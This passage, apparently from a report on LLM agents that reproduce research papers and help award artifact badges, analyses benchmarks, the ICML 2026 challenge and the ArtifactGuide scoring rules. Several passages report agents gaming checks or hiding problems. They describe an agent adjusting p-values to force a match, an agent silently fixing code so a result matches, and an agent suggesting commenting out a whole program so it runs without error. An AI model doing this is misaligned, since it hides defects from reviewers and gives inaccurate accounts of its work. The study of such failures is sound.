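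NeurIPS already asks for something similar in its checklist. Authors should provide the exact command and environment, and scripts for all results, but they may answer "No". *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (2026), which reprints the checklist, answers "No" and promises to release the code later.

Authors should also say which model file, dataset and settings produced each number. For seven RECLAIM papers, the released model description or settings file contradicts the paper. Authors should document the steps after the run just as carefully. One ReproBridge paper averages its results over six criteria and five seeds, but the released code does not compute that average. Sonnet 4.6 used one criterion, one seed and the wrong column, and reported 19.7. With the steps written out, it got 55.7, much closer to the paper's 58.6.

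Papers often omit running times and hardware, though both are easy to record. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the amount of computing needed directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 experiments. Logs and seeds are also scarce, even among researchers who build AI systems to do research. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of such systems come with code, but only 38% with seeds and records of the runs.

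Expected results help a person check the output but can mislead an agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* gave agents the code and data, with and without the original paper. Access to the original paper raised Claude Code's overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5%. But on ten tasks where necessary data was missing, its accuracy at recognising the problem fell from 100% to 63.3%. Authors can keep expected results in a separate file so that an evaluator can withhold them until the agent has finished.

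Baek and Pradel suggest that authors run an agent on their own artifact before releasing it, as do Wang and colleagues. An agent that starts on a clean machine, without the authors' help, will run into many of the same gaps as a reviewer. At that point the authors can still fix the gaps, and they know what any missing settings were.

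## Deciding whether the agent, the artifact or the paper is wrong

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 79.4% and an agent gets 71.2%. The agent may have used the wrong settings. The released code may contain a bug or differ from the version the authors ran. The results may vary that much from run to run. Or the paper may be wrong because of a mistake in the experiment or a typo in the table. The evaluator can't tell which from the mismatch alone, and there may be more than one cause.

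If a run crashes because the agent can't install a package, the artifact may have a real defect, or the agent may have missed a fix that another agent would find. The evaluator needs to identify the cause to decide whether to improve the agent, repair the artifact, do more runs or correct the paper.

### Narrowing down the cause

A mistake by the agent is the easiest explanation to check, provided the agent has left a reproduction script. If the script runs the released program with the documented settings and reports the output unchanged, the agent probably didn't cause the discrepancy. Any part of the analysis that the agent wrote itself is the first place to look for a mistake.

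Another attempt helps only if it is independent. Two runs of the same model can misread a vague sentence in the same way, and so can two people who share a script. Wang and colleagues barred the five people who produced ReproBridge's human reference runs from using one another's scripts or measurements. Repeated runs also show how much a result varies. If five runs land within a point of each other and the paper's number is eight points away, random variation is unlikely to explain the gap.

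The authors can often settle the question, because they may know which version of the code produced the table and may still have the original logs. But they have an interest in the answer, and some will have lost the files, as several had when the SIGMOD committee asked for them in 2008.

### Inconsistencies in papers with badges

While working on Artisan, Baek and Pradel found 20 tables that did not match the papers' artifacts, across 13 of the 23 papers in their benchmark. All 13 papers had a Reusable badge. The count excludes cases where the artifact included a warning that its results might differ.

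| Cause | Tables | Confirmed by the authors | Example (paper, then artifact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released artifact differs from the one used for the paper | 9 | 9 | 100, 68 |
| Transcription error | 5 | 3 | 1.15, 0.15 |
| Rounding error | 4 | Not reported to them | 66.3, 66.4 |
| Error in the artifact's code or data | 2 | 2 | 14, 1 |

The 1.15 comes from a study by Nam and colleagues of how a language model helps programmers understand code. Eder and Winter's paper on software tests that interfere with each other contains another transcription error, printing 8.13 × 10^285960 where the artifact gives 8.58 × 10^506. Both teams told Baek and Pradel that they planned to correct the errors.

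The mismatch of 14 against 1 came from a fault in the artifact for AXA, a program-analysis tool. The AXA team has since fixed the script that counted changed lines of code. An evaluator could not have known from the numbers alone that the error was in Nam and colleagues' table in one case and in AXA's script in the other, so someone had to trace each value to its source.

It is harder to decide what is wrong in the nine artifact differences, because each number may be correct for its own version of the code or data. In a paper on NPETest, which generates tests for Java programs, 27 entries in one table differ from what the released artifact produces. The paper may report its original results accurately, but readers can't check them with the released files.

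Baek and Pradel reported the 16 inconsistencies that went beyond rounding, and the papers' authors confirmed 14. Five of the 14 are in two papers that Pradel co-wrote, so he could have confirmed them himself. In other people's papers, the authors confirmed nine of 11, which is still strong support.

When a reproduction script appeared to be correct but its output differed from the paper, a person had to decide whether there was a real error and where it was. Baek and Pradel do not report how many suspected errors they investigated and dismissed, so we can't estimate from the 20 cases how often a mismatch from Artisan would be a false alarm.

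An agent can also hide an inconsistency by solving the task. Artisan did this when it adjusted the p-values for Zid and colleagues' table, which is not among the 20. An evaluator should therefore read the changes an agent made to reach a match, since each may indicate a fault in the artifact.

### What human-checked runs found

ReproBridge gives better evidence about how often the agent is at fault, because people attempted every task first. They started with 1,463 numbers from 36 machine learning papers.

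| Outcome of the human-checked runs | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the paper, with little variation between runs | 701 | 47.9% |
| Matched the paper, with more variation | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but disagreed with the paper | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Blocked by limits on computing or access | 65 | 4.4% |

The first two rows total 1,029 tasks, or 70.3%, and these became the benchmark. Given the authors' original code, agents failed on an average of about 243 of them. If the benchmark had also included the other 434 tasks, which people could not reproduce, and agents had failed on all of them, those tasks would have made up nearly two-thirds of the agents' failures.

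Not all of the 183 disagreements are errors in papers. Even if every published score were sound, about 5% of the 1,212 tasks that people managed to run, or 61, would disagree by chance, because Wang and colleagues used 95% intervals. Chance could therefore account for up to a third of the disagreements. Some of the rest may come from setups that all five people misunderstood.

Wang and colleagues warn that their figures come from a filtered set of papers and so are not a reproduction rate for the whole conference.

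### When the paper and the code disagree

*Manifold-Aware Perturbations*, one of the 36 papers, gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released code uses 0.001. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes a model, so a tenfold difference can change the results. ReproBridge's rule is to follow the paper and flag the conflict, noting where it occurs and which results it affects.

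Under this rule, the agent tests the experiment that the paper describes, which is the one worth testing because readers judge the claim by it. The rule also prevents the agent from trying both settings and keeping whichever gives the better match.

However, the published number came from code that ran, and the released code may be closer to that code than the paper's text is. If the 0.0001 is a typing error, an agent that follows the paper will run a different experiment from the one that produced the published number, and may fail to reproduce that number when the unmodified artifact would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues list setup conflicts and typing errors in papers among the main reasons that agents still failed with repaired and documented code.

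An evaluator with the resources to run both versions can learn more by doing so and reporting both results. If only the code's setting gives the published number, the paper probably describes the experiment wrongly. If only the paper's setting does, the released code is probably not the version used for the paper. If both do, the conflict makes little difference to that result. If neither does, something else is causing the mismatch with the published number.

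The repository's history can also help. For a paper on a model called HELIX, Claude Opus 5 restored the architecture described in the paper but kept the batch size and learning rate in the released code. While preparing a documented version of the artifact, ReproBridge found a revision in the repository that matched the paper's architecture and used its settings. A later attempt with those settings matched the paper on both results that Wang and colleagues describe.

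Conflicts like these are common. An agent-assisted reading of the papers and code found 238 contradictions, affecting 669 tasks. Nobody has checked all 238 by hand or measured how much they change the results.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used their system, AuditOwl, to compare the text and code of 87 randomly sampled papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven machine learning researchers evaluated 120 of them and judged only 1.7% incorrect, or 10% incorrect or trivial. So an agent can be quite reliable at showing that a paper and its code differ. Finding out whether the difference changes a published number usually requires running the experiment.

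### The ICML 2026 challenge

Agents have also tested claims on a much larger scale, with far less human checking. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, invited volunteers to use their own coding agents on papers accepted at ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 extracted claims.

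Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a separate logbook page for each major claim. The agent first tested its code on a small run, then had to run at least one larger experiment where feasible and record the command, the hardware, the result and the scale relative to the paper. If a paper had no released code, the agent had to write its own. The challenge therefore mixed reproduction with replication, and a failure on a paper without code may come from the agent's own code.

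An automated judge read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. Under Hugging Face's (2026) scoring rules, a full reproduction and a full falsification each earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned none. Participants could replace a paid language model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution. This is a reasonable way to keep costs down, but when such an experiment fails, the replacement model is another possible cause.

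The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small.

A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the results from the challenge's public files and found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had 267 falsifications, and another participant had verified the same claim in 142 of those cases.

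One conflict concerned a mathematical result that should hold for values of a parameter, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 in 60 configurations and found that the result failed. Another participant's agent tested four values from 0.1 to 0.5, where the result held, and attributed a miss near 0.66 to slow convergence. The same judge model, GLM-5.2, accepted both logbooks because each one's evidence supported its conclusion. The commenter noted that the verdict applies to the logbook rather than the paper.

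The test that falsified the claim was the better one here, so a majority vote among logbooks would be a poor way to settle conflicts. Ten agents that avoided the endpoint would outvote the one that tried it. Someone has to compare what each agent tested with what the paper claims.

Abid reports that some of the claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong on further review. Others held up, including findings that a theorem about robustness was flawed, that the loss function in a paper's code differed from the one in its theory, and that padding tokens (filler that makes inputs the same length) had distorted an evaluation. Some of the authors contacted had confirmed the findings and begun corrections. Abid concludes that agents can help with the growing volume of papers but that people still need to look for flawed assumptions and interpret long-run behaviour.

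### Small tests of large claims

Most participants could not afford full-scale experiments. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 applicants received $20 each in computing credit. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the conference's top papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 of them at more than $100,000.

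A scaled-down experiment may use fewer examples, a smaller model or less training. Fewer examples make the result noisier. Suppose an old method answers 60% of questions correctly and a new one 62%. If their errors are independent and each is tested on 10,000 questions, the new method will almost always score higher. With 100 questions each, it will fail to score higher about 40% of the time, even though the paper's claim of an improvement is true.

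More repetitions can reduce that noise, but they can't make up for testing at a smaller scale. A technique that stabilises the training of very large models may do nothing for a small one that was already stable. A hundred small runs would then correctly show that the technique doesn't help small models, but they wouldn't test the paper's claim about large ones.

One verdict on Hugging Face states that a paper's claim about finding where a photograph was taken "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The wording is accurate, but a reader who overlooks "at reduced scale" will mistake an inconclusive test for a finding that the paper is wrong.

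Small tests can't confirm large claims either. The logbook *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* examines the claim that when models can write an answer's tokens in any order, the problems they solve this way are mostly ones they can also solve from left to right. The agent gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, measured its accuracy and the length of its answers, and called the outcome "directionally consistent" with the paper. It never compared the two orders, so its result has no bearing on the claim, and testing more problems the same way wouldn't have changed that.

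A small test can refute a claim that covers small cases. One valid counterexample with three neurons disproves a theorem about every network. Similarly, a valid counterexample on a small model refutes a claim that a method works at all model sizes. The evaluator therefore needs to establish the scope of the claim before choosing the experiment.

### What a false accusation costs

Researchers whose paper is wrongly declared irreproducible may have to find old code, rerun expensive experiments and answer questions from colleagues to defend a correct result. More people will probably see the accusation than the reply. Even if the judge in the ICML challenge wrongly accepted falsifications for only 1% of the 35,908 claims, it would produce about 360 false accusations.

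The scoring gave participants little reason to be cautious. A failed small experiment earned at most one point if the judge treated it as a toy experiment, and two if the judge accepted it as a falsification. The organisers checked the winners' results, but the other verdicts remain public.

Press coverage can conflate different kinds of failure. 机器之心 reports that SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, completed reproductions of 105 top ICML papers and that only eight had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. The problems included broken dependencies, missing files and models no longer online, as well as results that disagreed with the papers. The article presents these figures alongside an OpenAI researcher's charge that conference papers contain too much exaggeration and fabrication. But a missing file is a fault in the artifact and is very weak evidence that anyone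 made up a result.

Leaving real errors in place also does harm. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p, a text-generation method that had earned a prestigious place at a 2025 conference. The labmate then found that almost any such method could look best if the comparison did not control for how much each was tuned. *Position* (2025) argues that conferences should create a track for refutations and critiques, partly because flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them.

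Peer-reviewed checking happens only on a small scale. ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year's event, an official track at NeurIPS. Most disputed results will never get that much attention, so the wording of an ordinary evaluation report matters a good deal.

### Calling a result irreproducible

Evaluators can avoid many false accusations by making each verdict only as strong as the evidence supports, for example by using the following scale.

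| Evidence | Justified verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped, and nobody has found out why | Attempt incomplete |
| A person has confirmed that a necessary file is missing or a program is faulty | Blocked by the artifact, with the defect named |
| A smaller experiment gave a different result | Not observed at this scale; full claim untested |
| One full-scale run gave a different result | Not reproduced in this attempt |
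| Several independent full-scale runs agree with each other and disagree with the paper | Not reproducible from the released artifact |
| The same, and someone has located the cause | Error in the paper or artifact, with its location |

A paper can be correct even if its results are "not reproducible from the released artifact." That label would apply to nine tables in Baek and Pradel's benchmark because the released code or data was a different version from the one used in the paper, but the original results may have been correct.

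Concluding that the paper is wrong can require much less computing than concluding that the agent or the artifact is. An agent can confirm a typing error without repeating experiments if the correct value is in the authors' own output, and it can confirm a mistake in a proof without running any.

Before publishing either of the last two verdicts, the evaluator should send the authors the script, the output and the exact claim in dispute, and give them time to answer. They may recognise the problem and correct it, or point to a setting that the evaluator missed. If they don't reply, the evaluator should record that but still base the verdict on the evidence, since not replying isn't an admission of error.

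## Awarding badges and assisting human reviewers

A committee may not know which badge to award even when an agent regenerates every number in a table. Badges also depend on whether people outside the project can follow the instructions, how much the evaluator had to repair, which of the paper's claims the output supports, and whether other researchers could use the code for new work.

OOPSLA's organisers suggest that their 2026 reviewers note any significant changes they made to get the artifact running, consider whether they could use it as a baseline in follow-up research, and try simple experiments that go beyond the paper. The organisers also caution authors about artifacts that run but produce output reviewers can't interpret, such as a list of warnings that doesn't show which ones are false alarms.

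An agent's repairs can hide a defect. In the RECLAIM benchmark, an agent reproduced a result by correcting two lines that had kept the paper's method, LayerNorm Scaling, switched off. The number matched, but the released code does not run the method. At a conference, a reviewer would normally report the fault and the authors would fix it. ACSAC, a computer security conference, lets authors update their artifacts without restriction during its 2026 evaluation, and reviewers judge the last version regardless of problems in earlier ones. Its guide asks reviewers to spend most of their time auditing artifacts rather than debugging them, since making the artifact work is the authors' responsibility. If an agent fixes everything without reporting it, it does the authors' job and nobody learns that the artifact was broken.

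### ArtifactGuide's scoring rules

ACM's definitions leave reviewers to decide how much repair is acceptable and how much evidence is enough. Wu and colleagues wrote more detailed rules, called ArtifactGuide, for both people and agents. They began with ACM's policy and the guidelines of four software engineering conferences, interviewed 20 people who had evaluated, prepared or reproduced artifacts, and tried a draft on 24 artifacts.

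In that trial, two of the researchers agreed on the badge for only about half of the artifacts. This was partly because they were unsure whether an Available artifact has to be complete, whether Reusable requires the reviewer to create new inputs, and whether a dependence on outside services should block a score. They clarified the rules, scored the same 24 artifacts again and agreed on all of them. This agreement is weak evidence for the final version of the rules, because a third researcher had already settled the disputed cases.

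An evaluation under ArtifactGuide starts with an availability check. The artifact must be public and downloadable, have a README or another clear starting point, and contain relevant material beyond the paper's text. An artifact that fails this check gets no badge, and the evaluation ends. Otherwise, the reviewer rates the artifact on five dimensions, scoring each as reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept.

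| Dimension | What a weak accept requires |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Explains the goal, setup, workflow, inputs, outputs and connection to the paper, with only minor gaps |
| Environment | Reaches a usable state without changes to the method or experiment |
| Workflow | Runs and produces valid output without such changes |
| Claim support | The output corresponds to at least one method, claim, result or experiment in the paper |
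| Reusability | The artifact works on a new input, configuration or scenario |

The reviewer also records the most serious repair, on a scale from I0 to I4.

| Level | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| I0 | Followed the instructions as written |
| I1 | Installed dependencies, set environment variables or chose compatible versions |
| I2 | Fixed paths, commands, waiting times or the order in which programs start |
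| I3 | Changed settings, wrappers or secondary scripts without changing what the experiment computes |
| I4 | Changed the algorithm, model, metric, experiment, core data processing or the way results are generated |

A second scale describes the evidence.

| Level | What the reviewer has |
|---|---|
| E0 | No evidence from running anything |
| E1 | Only static or precomputed material |
| E2 | Valid output from running a representative workflow |
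| E3 | The paper's results, from running all or nearly all of the main workflow |

A representative workflow has to come from the authors' instructions or scripts and produce output that the reviewer can connect to the paper. If the workflow covers only part of the experiments, the reviewer must say so.

The badge then follows from fixed rules:

- Available: the artifact passes the gate.
- Functional: it is Available, scores at least a weak accept for environment, workflow and claim support, has evidence at E2 or E3, and needed no I4 repair.
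- Reusable: it is Functional, scores at least a weak accept for documentation and reusability, and worked when the reviewer tried it on something new.

Many of the agents' repairs in the earlier examples are easy to place on this scale. Going back to an old version of R is I1, and redirecting a hard-coded path is I2. I3 and I4 are harder to tell apart, and an artifact can lose its badge depending on which one applies. When Artisan adjusted the p-values in Zid and colleagues' table, it changed how the results were generated, which suggests I4, but the paper specifies the adjustment.

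ArtifactGuide's rules differ from ACM's in a few ways. ACM requires adequate documentation for Functional, while ArtifactGuide scores documentation only for Reusable. ACM also lets an artifact be Functional without being Available. ArtifactGuide doesn't cover the Results Reproduced badge, so it sets no tolerance for comparing numbers. PoPETs, a journal of privacy research with its own artifact evaluation, sets one for its Reproduced badge. Its 2026 rules require authors to link each main claim to an experiment, and reviewers should generally get within 5% of the reported value, or at least see results that agree with the claim qualitatively. An agent like Artisan could help with this part of an evaluation.

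### An invented example

Suppose a paper presents a tool for finding memory leaks, and its main table lists 41 leaks in ten programs. The artifact is public and has a README. A reviewer installs a missing library (I1) and corrects a file path (I2). Testing all ten programs would take days, so the reviewer runs the artifact's script on three of them and finds 13 leaks, matching the table's count for those three. According to the README, the tool works on any C program, but there are no instructions for preparing one, and the reviewer tries to analyse a new program and fails.

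| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Availability gate | Pass |
| Documentation | Weak accept |
| Environment | Weak accept |
| Workflow | Weak accept |
| Claim support | Weak accept |
| Reusability | Weak reject |
| Most serious repair | I2 |
| Evidence | E2 |

The artifact is Functional but not Reusable. It would be only Available in two other cases, even though the reviewer would still have the paper's number, 13 leaks. In the first, the script reports 15 leaks and the reviewer gets 13 by rewriting the rule for counting duplicates, which is an I4 repair. In the second, the reviewer never gets the tool to run and finds the 13 in a stored results file, which is E1 evidence.

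### How ArtifactCopilot gathers evidence

Wu and colleagues also built ArtifactCopilot, an agent that applies ArtifactGuide by working through the gate and the five dimensions in a fixed order. Written instructions for each phase specify the goal, the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must submit and when the phase is complete. For instance, the agent mostly reads while assessing documentation, and when building the environment it can install packages but not run the paper's experiments.

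At the end of each phase, the agent submits its logs and conclusions. Ordinary software checks that the required files exist, and a language model then checks whether the logs support the conclusions. If either check fails, the agent has to add evidence or revise its conclusions before it can continue.

The scaffold records each repair and its level as the agent makes it, so the agent can't understate a repair after the run has succeeded. Fixed rules then determine the badge from the saved scores. The final report links every score to the relevant output or log, so a human reviewer can inspect the evidence and overrule the agent.

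### The test on 60 artifacts

To test ArtifactCopilot, Wu and colleagues started with 369 artifacts from recent software engineering papers. After a quick inspection, they sampled 30 that seemed likely to be at least Functional, 20 borderline cases and 10 that seemed likely to fail the gate. Two of the researchers evaluated all 60 with ArtifactGuide, and a third helped settle disagreements. Six artifacts received no badge, 20 were only Available, 13 were Functional and 21 were Reusable.

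Before they discussed the disagreements, the two researchers' badges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both researchers had assigned badges at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed about 29% of the time. Given that rate of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.85 corresponds to agreement on about 54 of the 60 artifacts.

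Wu and colleagues based the reference badges on their own rubric rather than on the conferences' decisions, because artifacts can stop working after a conference has awarded a badge. The test therefore measures how well an agent applies ArtifactGuide. An agent that followed ACM's policy perfectly would lose points wherever that policy differs from ArtifactGuide, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out some bias.

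They compared ArtifactCopilot with three general coding agents and with ExecutionAgent, which sets up ordinary software projects. Every system used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and evaluated every artifact three times. The other agents worked under three sets of instructions: ACM's policy, ArtifactGuide, and ArtifactGuide together with ArtifactCopilot's phase instructions. The table shows how often each system chose the reference badge.

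| System | ACM policy | ArtifactGuide | ArtifactGuide and phase instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 48.9% | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| Cline | 34.4% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| Codex | 39.4% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| ExecutionAgent | 31.1% | 33.9% | 32.8% |
| ArtifactCopilot | – | – | 70.6% |

Given only ACM's policy, Cline and ExecutionAgent did no better than a program that always answered "Reusable", which would have scored 35%. More detailed instructions helped all three coding agents. ArtifactGuide alone added between 7 and 18 percentage points. The paper's abstract attributes gains of 10.55 to 28.34 points to it, but those figures include the effect of the phase instructions.

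ArtifactCopilot chose the reference badge in 127 of 180 evaluations, slightly more than the best competitor, Codex, which chose it in 122. They differ much more in the kind of mistakes they make, as the counts for Functional or better show. These counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Decision on Functional or better | ArtifactCopilot | Codex with all instructions |
|---|---|---|
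| Correctly awarded | 72 | 93 |
| Wrongly awarded | 1 | 16 |
| Wrongly withheld | 30 | 9 |
| Correctly withheld | 77 | 62 |

ArtifactCopilot awards badges cautiously. When it awarded Functional or better, it was almost always right (a precision of 98.55%), but 28% of the artifacts it turned down deserved the badge. It was even stricter about Reusable, where its precision was 87% and it missed about half of the artifacts that the researchers considered Reusable (a recall of 49%). A committee could use its positive decisions as a strong first opinion, but a person would have to review the negative ones.

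ArtifactCopilot missed some badges because it gave up too early. When one documented way to run an artifact hit a technical failure, it lowered the score, while Codex tried the authors' other instructions. But many of the errors came after the artifact was running. The most common were disagreements about whether the output supports one of the paper's claims and whether a demonstration counts as real reuse. People also had trouble with reuse in the trial on 24 artifacts.

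The badge also depended on the run. ArtifactCopilot gave the same badge all three times to only 32 of the 60 artifacts. For 27 others, two of the three runs agreed, and one artifact got three different badges. Codex gave the same badge each time to 37 artifacts, but 10% of its runs failed, mostly because the session contained more text than the model could handle. None of ArtifactCopilot's runs failed.

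An author whose artifact narrowly missed a badge could reasonably ask for another run. ArtifactCopilot's model fees average 12.5 cents per evaluation, so a committee could afford to run it three times and award the majority badge. This would have produced a majority in 59 of the 60 cases, but the published results don't show whether the majority would have been correct more often than a single run.

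### A toolkit for security papers

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* describes a toolkit that gives reviewers information to use in choosing a badge but doesn't choose one itself. It first screens the paper and README, then has an agent try to run the code, and finally checks the study's method for weaknesses.

The screen uses the numbers inside a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. As the model reads a text, it builds up a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents the text. Heye and colleagues gave the model each of 12 sample papers twice, once with a prompt describing the paper as easy to reproduce and once with a prompt describing it as difficult. They took the difference between the two vectors for each paper and used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the main direction, *c*, in these differences. To score a new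 paper with vector *v*, the screen measures how far *v* extends in that direction:

score = (*v* · *c*) ÷ ‖*c*‖

If a paper scores below a cutoff, its artifact counts as unlikely to run. Heye and colleagues chose the cutoff to let through as many runnable artifacts as possible.

They compared the toolkit with an earlier study by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent more than eight person-years manually checking the artifacts of machine learning papers from leading security conferences. The toolkit's second stage, an agent using GPT-4o mini, successfully ran 23 (28%) of the 82 artifacts that the earlier team had run. Some failed because the test setup had no graphical desktop or special hardware. GPT-4o mini is also old, and newer models solve nearly all of CORE-Bench's setup tasks, so the 28% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

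The agent also reported success on 46 artifacts that the earlier team could not run. It may have repaired some of them, but other reported successes may be false. During development, the agent once suggested commenting out an entire program, which would have made it finish without an error but compute nothing. Heye and colleagues changed the prompt to prevent this. ArtifactGuide would reject such a run because it produces no valid output.

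The third stage looks for pitfalls that rerunning the code would not reveal, such as testing a security tool only in a laboratory. It scores the paper's text the same way the screen does, with a separate direction for each pitfall. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% for seven pitfalls. However, the dataset has only 30 papers, and Heye and colleagues used ten of them to find the directions, so the difference between 90% and 100% is only one or two errors. They also had to exclude sampling bias because 90% of the papers have it, which left too few without it to learn from.

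### Checking files against a list

In *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation*, Amougou Mbida and Angermeir (2026) present a prototype that inspects an artifact's files without running the experiments. They collected 380 requirements from 34 sources, including conference guidelines and journal policies, and merged them into 51 criteria. The prototype checks 31 of these, such as whether the README has exact commands for every experiment. It marks a criterion as failed if it can't find evidence that the artifact meets it, and cites files to support its decisions.

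The two researchers ran the prototype ten times on each of five artifacts from papers they knew. Its results were 91.4% consistent between runs and agreed with the researchers' own assessments 75.4% of the time. Agreement was highest for code and environment, at 84.6%, and lowest for experimental rigour, at 38.0%. The prototype often repeated the same mistake, so its consistency is a poor measure of its accuracy here.

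The researchers agreed with only 56.7% of the failures the system flagged. It might penalise an artifact for reproducing everything with a single script instead of a separate command for each figure. It also required trained model weights from replication studies that had not trained a new model.

An author can ignore a false alarm like this in a minute or two, and a report costs $0.71 on average. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir compare the prototype to a linter, a program that points out likely mistakes in code before anyone runs it. Seven researchers who tried the prototype on their own artifacts rated its accuracy 3.17 out of 5 on average, though their scores varied widely. Some found that it worked better on code than on qualitative studies.

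### Rejecting artifacts without running them

Heye and colleagues suggest using their screen to discard artifacts that are unlikely to run, before anyone spends time or computing power on them. They point to its recall of almost 95%, meaning it let through 53 of the 56 runnable artifacts in the test.

But the screen let through almost everything. Of 130 papers, it rejected only six, and three of those had runnable code.

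| | Code ran for the earlier team | Code did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the screen | 53 | 71 |
| Rejected by the screen | 3 | 3 |

The screen slightly lowered the share of runnable artifacts among those sent to the next stage, from 43.1% to 42.7%. It saved work on three broken artifacts but wrongly rejected three working ones, so in this test it gave no useful information about which artifacts would run.

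The toolkit's headline accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. Its first two stages together classified 72.2% of 126 papers correctly, but labelling every paper "doesn't run" would have scored 73.8%. Only 33 of the papers counted as runnable in this test, and the toolkit found nine of them.

A better screen might find more of the broken artifacts, but it would still measure how reproducible a paper appears from its text. Authors could improve their score by rewriting the README without fixing the code, and working code with a terse README could be wrongly flagged as broken. Documentation is some evidence of whether code runs, since the well-documented artifacts in Muttakin and colleagues' sample ran far more often. That justifies asking authors for better instructions, which a conference can do within days.

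Screening artifacts by their text also saves little. A complete evaluation by ArtifactCopilot costs about as much in model fees as a few seconds of a reviewer's time, although experiments that need graphics processors cost more. If an agent can cheaply try to run the code, there is little reason to reject an artifact based on its text. In Heye and colleagues' design, human experts see the screening results and can still send a rejected artifact to the next stage, but this safeguard is useful only if they check the rejections.

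They also propose running automated checks on submissions before a conference accepts any papers. A false rejection could then keep a paper from being published. The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium already rejects papers whose authors withhold their artifacts without a good reason. ArtifactCopilot's availability gate is more reliable than the text screen because it checks concrete facts, such as whether a download works. However, it wrongly failed 4 of 162 evaluations of artifacts that should have passed, so a person should confirm a failure before it affects the paper.

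### How much time an agent saves

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study to measure how much an agent helps a person reproduce a result. The 25 supervised sessions whose obstacles they counted made up half of the study. In the other half, the same people worked without AI.

The study used 20 papers, which were either award-winning machine learning papers or social science papers from a replication institute's dataset. The researchers chose one result from each. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, acted as evaluators. Each attempted ten papers that they had not come across during paper selection, five with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI) and five without. At least one evaluator attempted each paper with the agent and another without it. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but had to avoid AI tools, including AI summaries in search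 results. Every session had a three-hour limit.

Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as assisted ones, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the assisted ones did.

In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help beyond someone starting the machine and giving it the task. In one of the other six, the agent made major errors and the evaluator had to redirect it. In another, it spent a long time on the wrong approach before suggesting a better one, which worked once the evaluator approved it. Evaluators said the agent was useful for setting up the environment in all 25 sessions and for running the code in 23.

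The researchers also compared 39 cases in which a person and an agent met the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered more completely in 11 cases and the person in six, and they tied in the other 22.

The study did not measure whether the reproductions were correct, and its only reference was the number in the paper. So the results show that people finished faster with an agent, but not that their conclusions were as good as without one. The evaluators were also running the study, so they knew its aim.

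Doubling the speed of reproduction shortens a review by less than half, because reviewers also have to read the paper, write the review and discuss it. ACM CAIS's *Call for AEC Members* for 2026 estimates that all of this takes 10 to 20 hours per artifact. Suppose a review takes 15 hours, six of them spent installing and running the code. At 2.11 times the speed, those six hours would shrink to about 2.8 and the whole review to 11.8, a saving of 21%. Reviewers might save more in practice if they can do other things while the agent works alone, but Nadgir and colleagues measured how long the sessions took and not how much attention they required.

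### Whether reviewers check the agent's report

Wu and colleagues tested whether ArtifactCopilot's reports help people evaluate artifacts. Eight researchers with at least three years' experience in software engineering each carried out four evaluations using ArtifactGuide, and for two of these they also had a report from ArtifactCopilot. The eight artifacts came from earlier work in the researchers' own laboratory, and nobody evaluated the same artifact both with and without a report.

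Reviewers with a report rated their confidence at 4.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.63 for those without one. Those with a report rated it 4.44 for helping them find evidence and 4.50 for making clear what the evaluation had and had not covered. Wu and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive because the study is small.

In 15 of the 16 evaluations with a report, the reviewer reached the same decision as ArtifactCopilot. The reports may have been right, or the reviewers may have deferred to them. In the larger test, ArtifactCopilot matched the reference badge only 71% of the time. If it had been equally accurate here, about 11 of the 16 reports would have had the right badge, and some reviewers would have accepted a wrong one. These artifacts may have been easier to evaluate, though. The study reports no reference badges for them, so we can't tell whether the reviewers' higher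 confidence came with better decisions.

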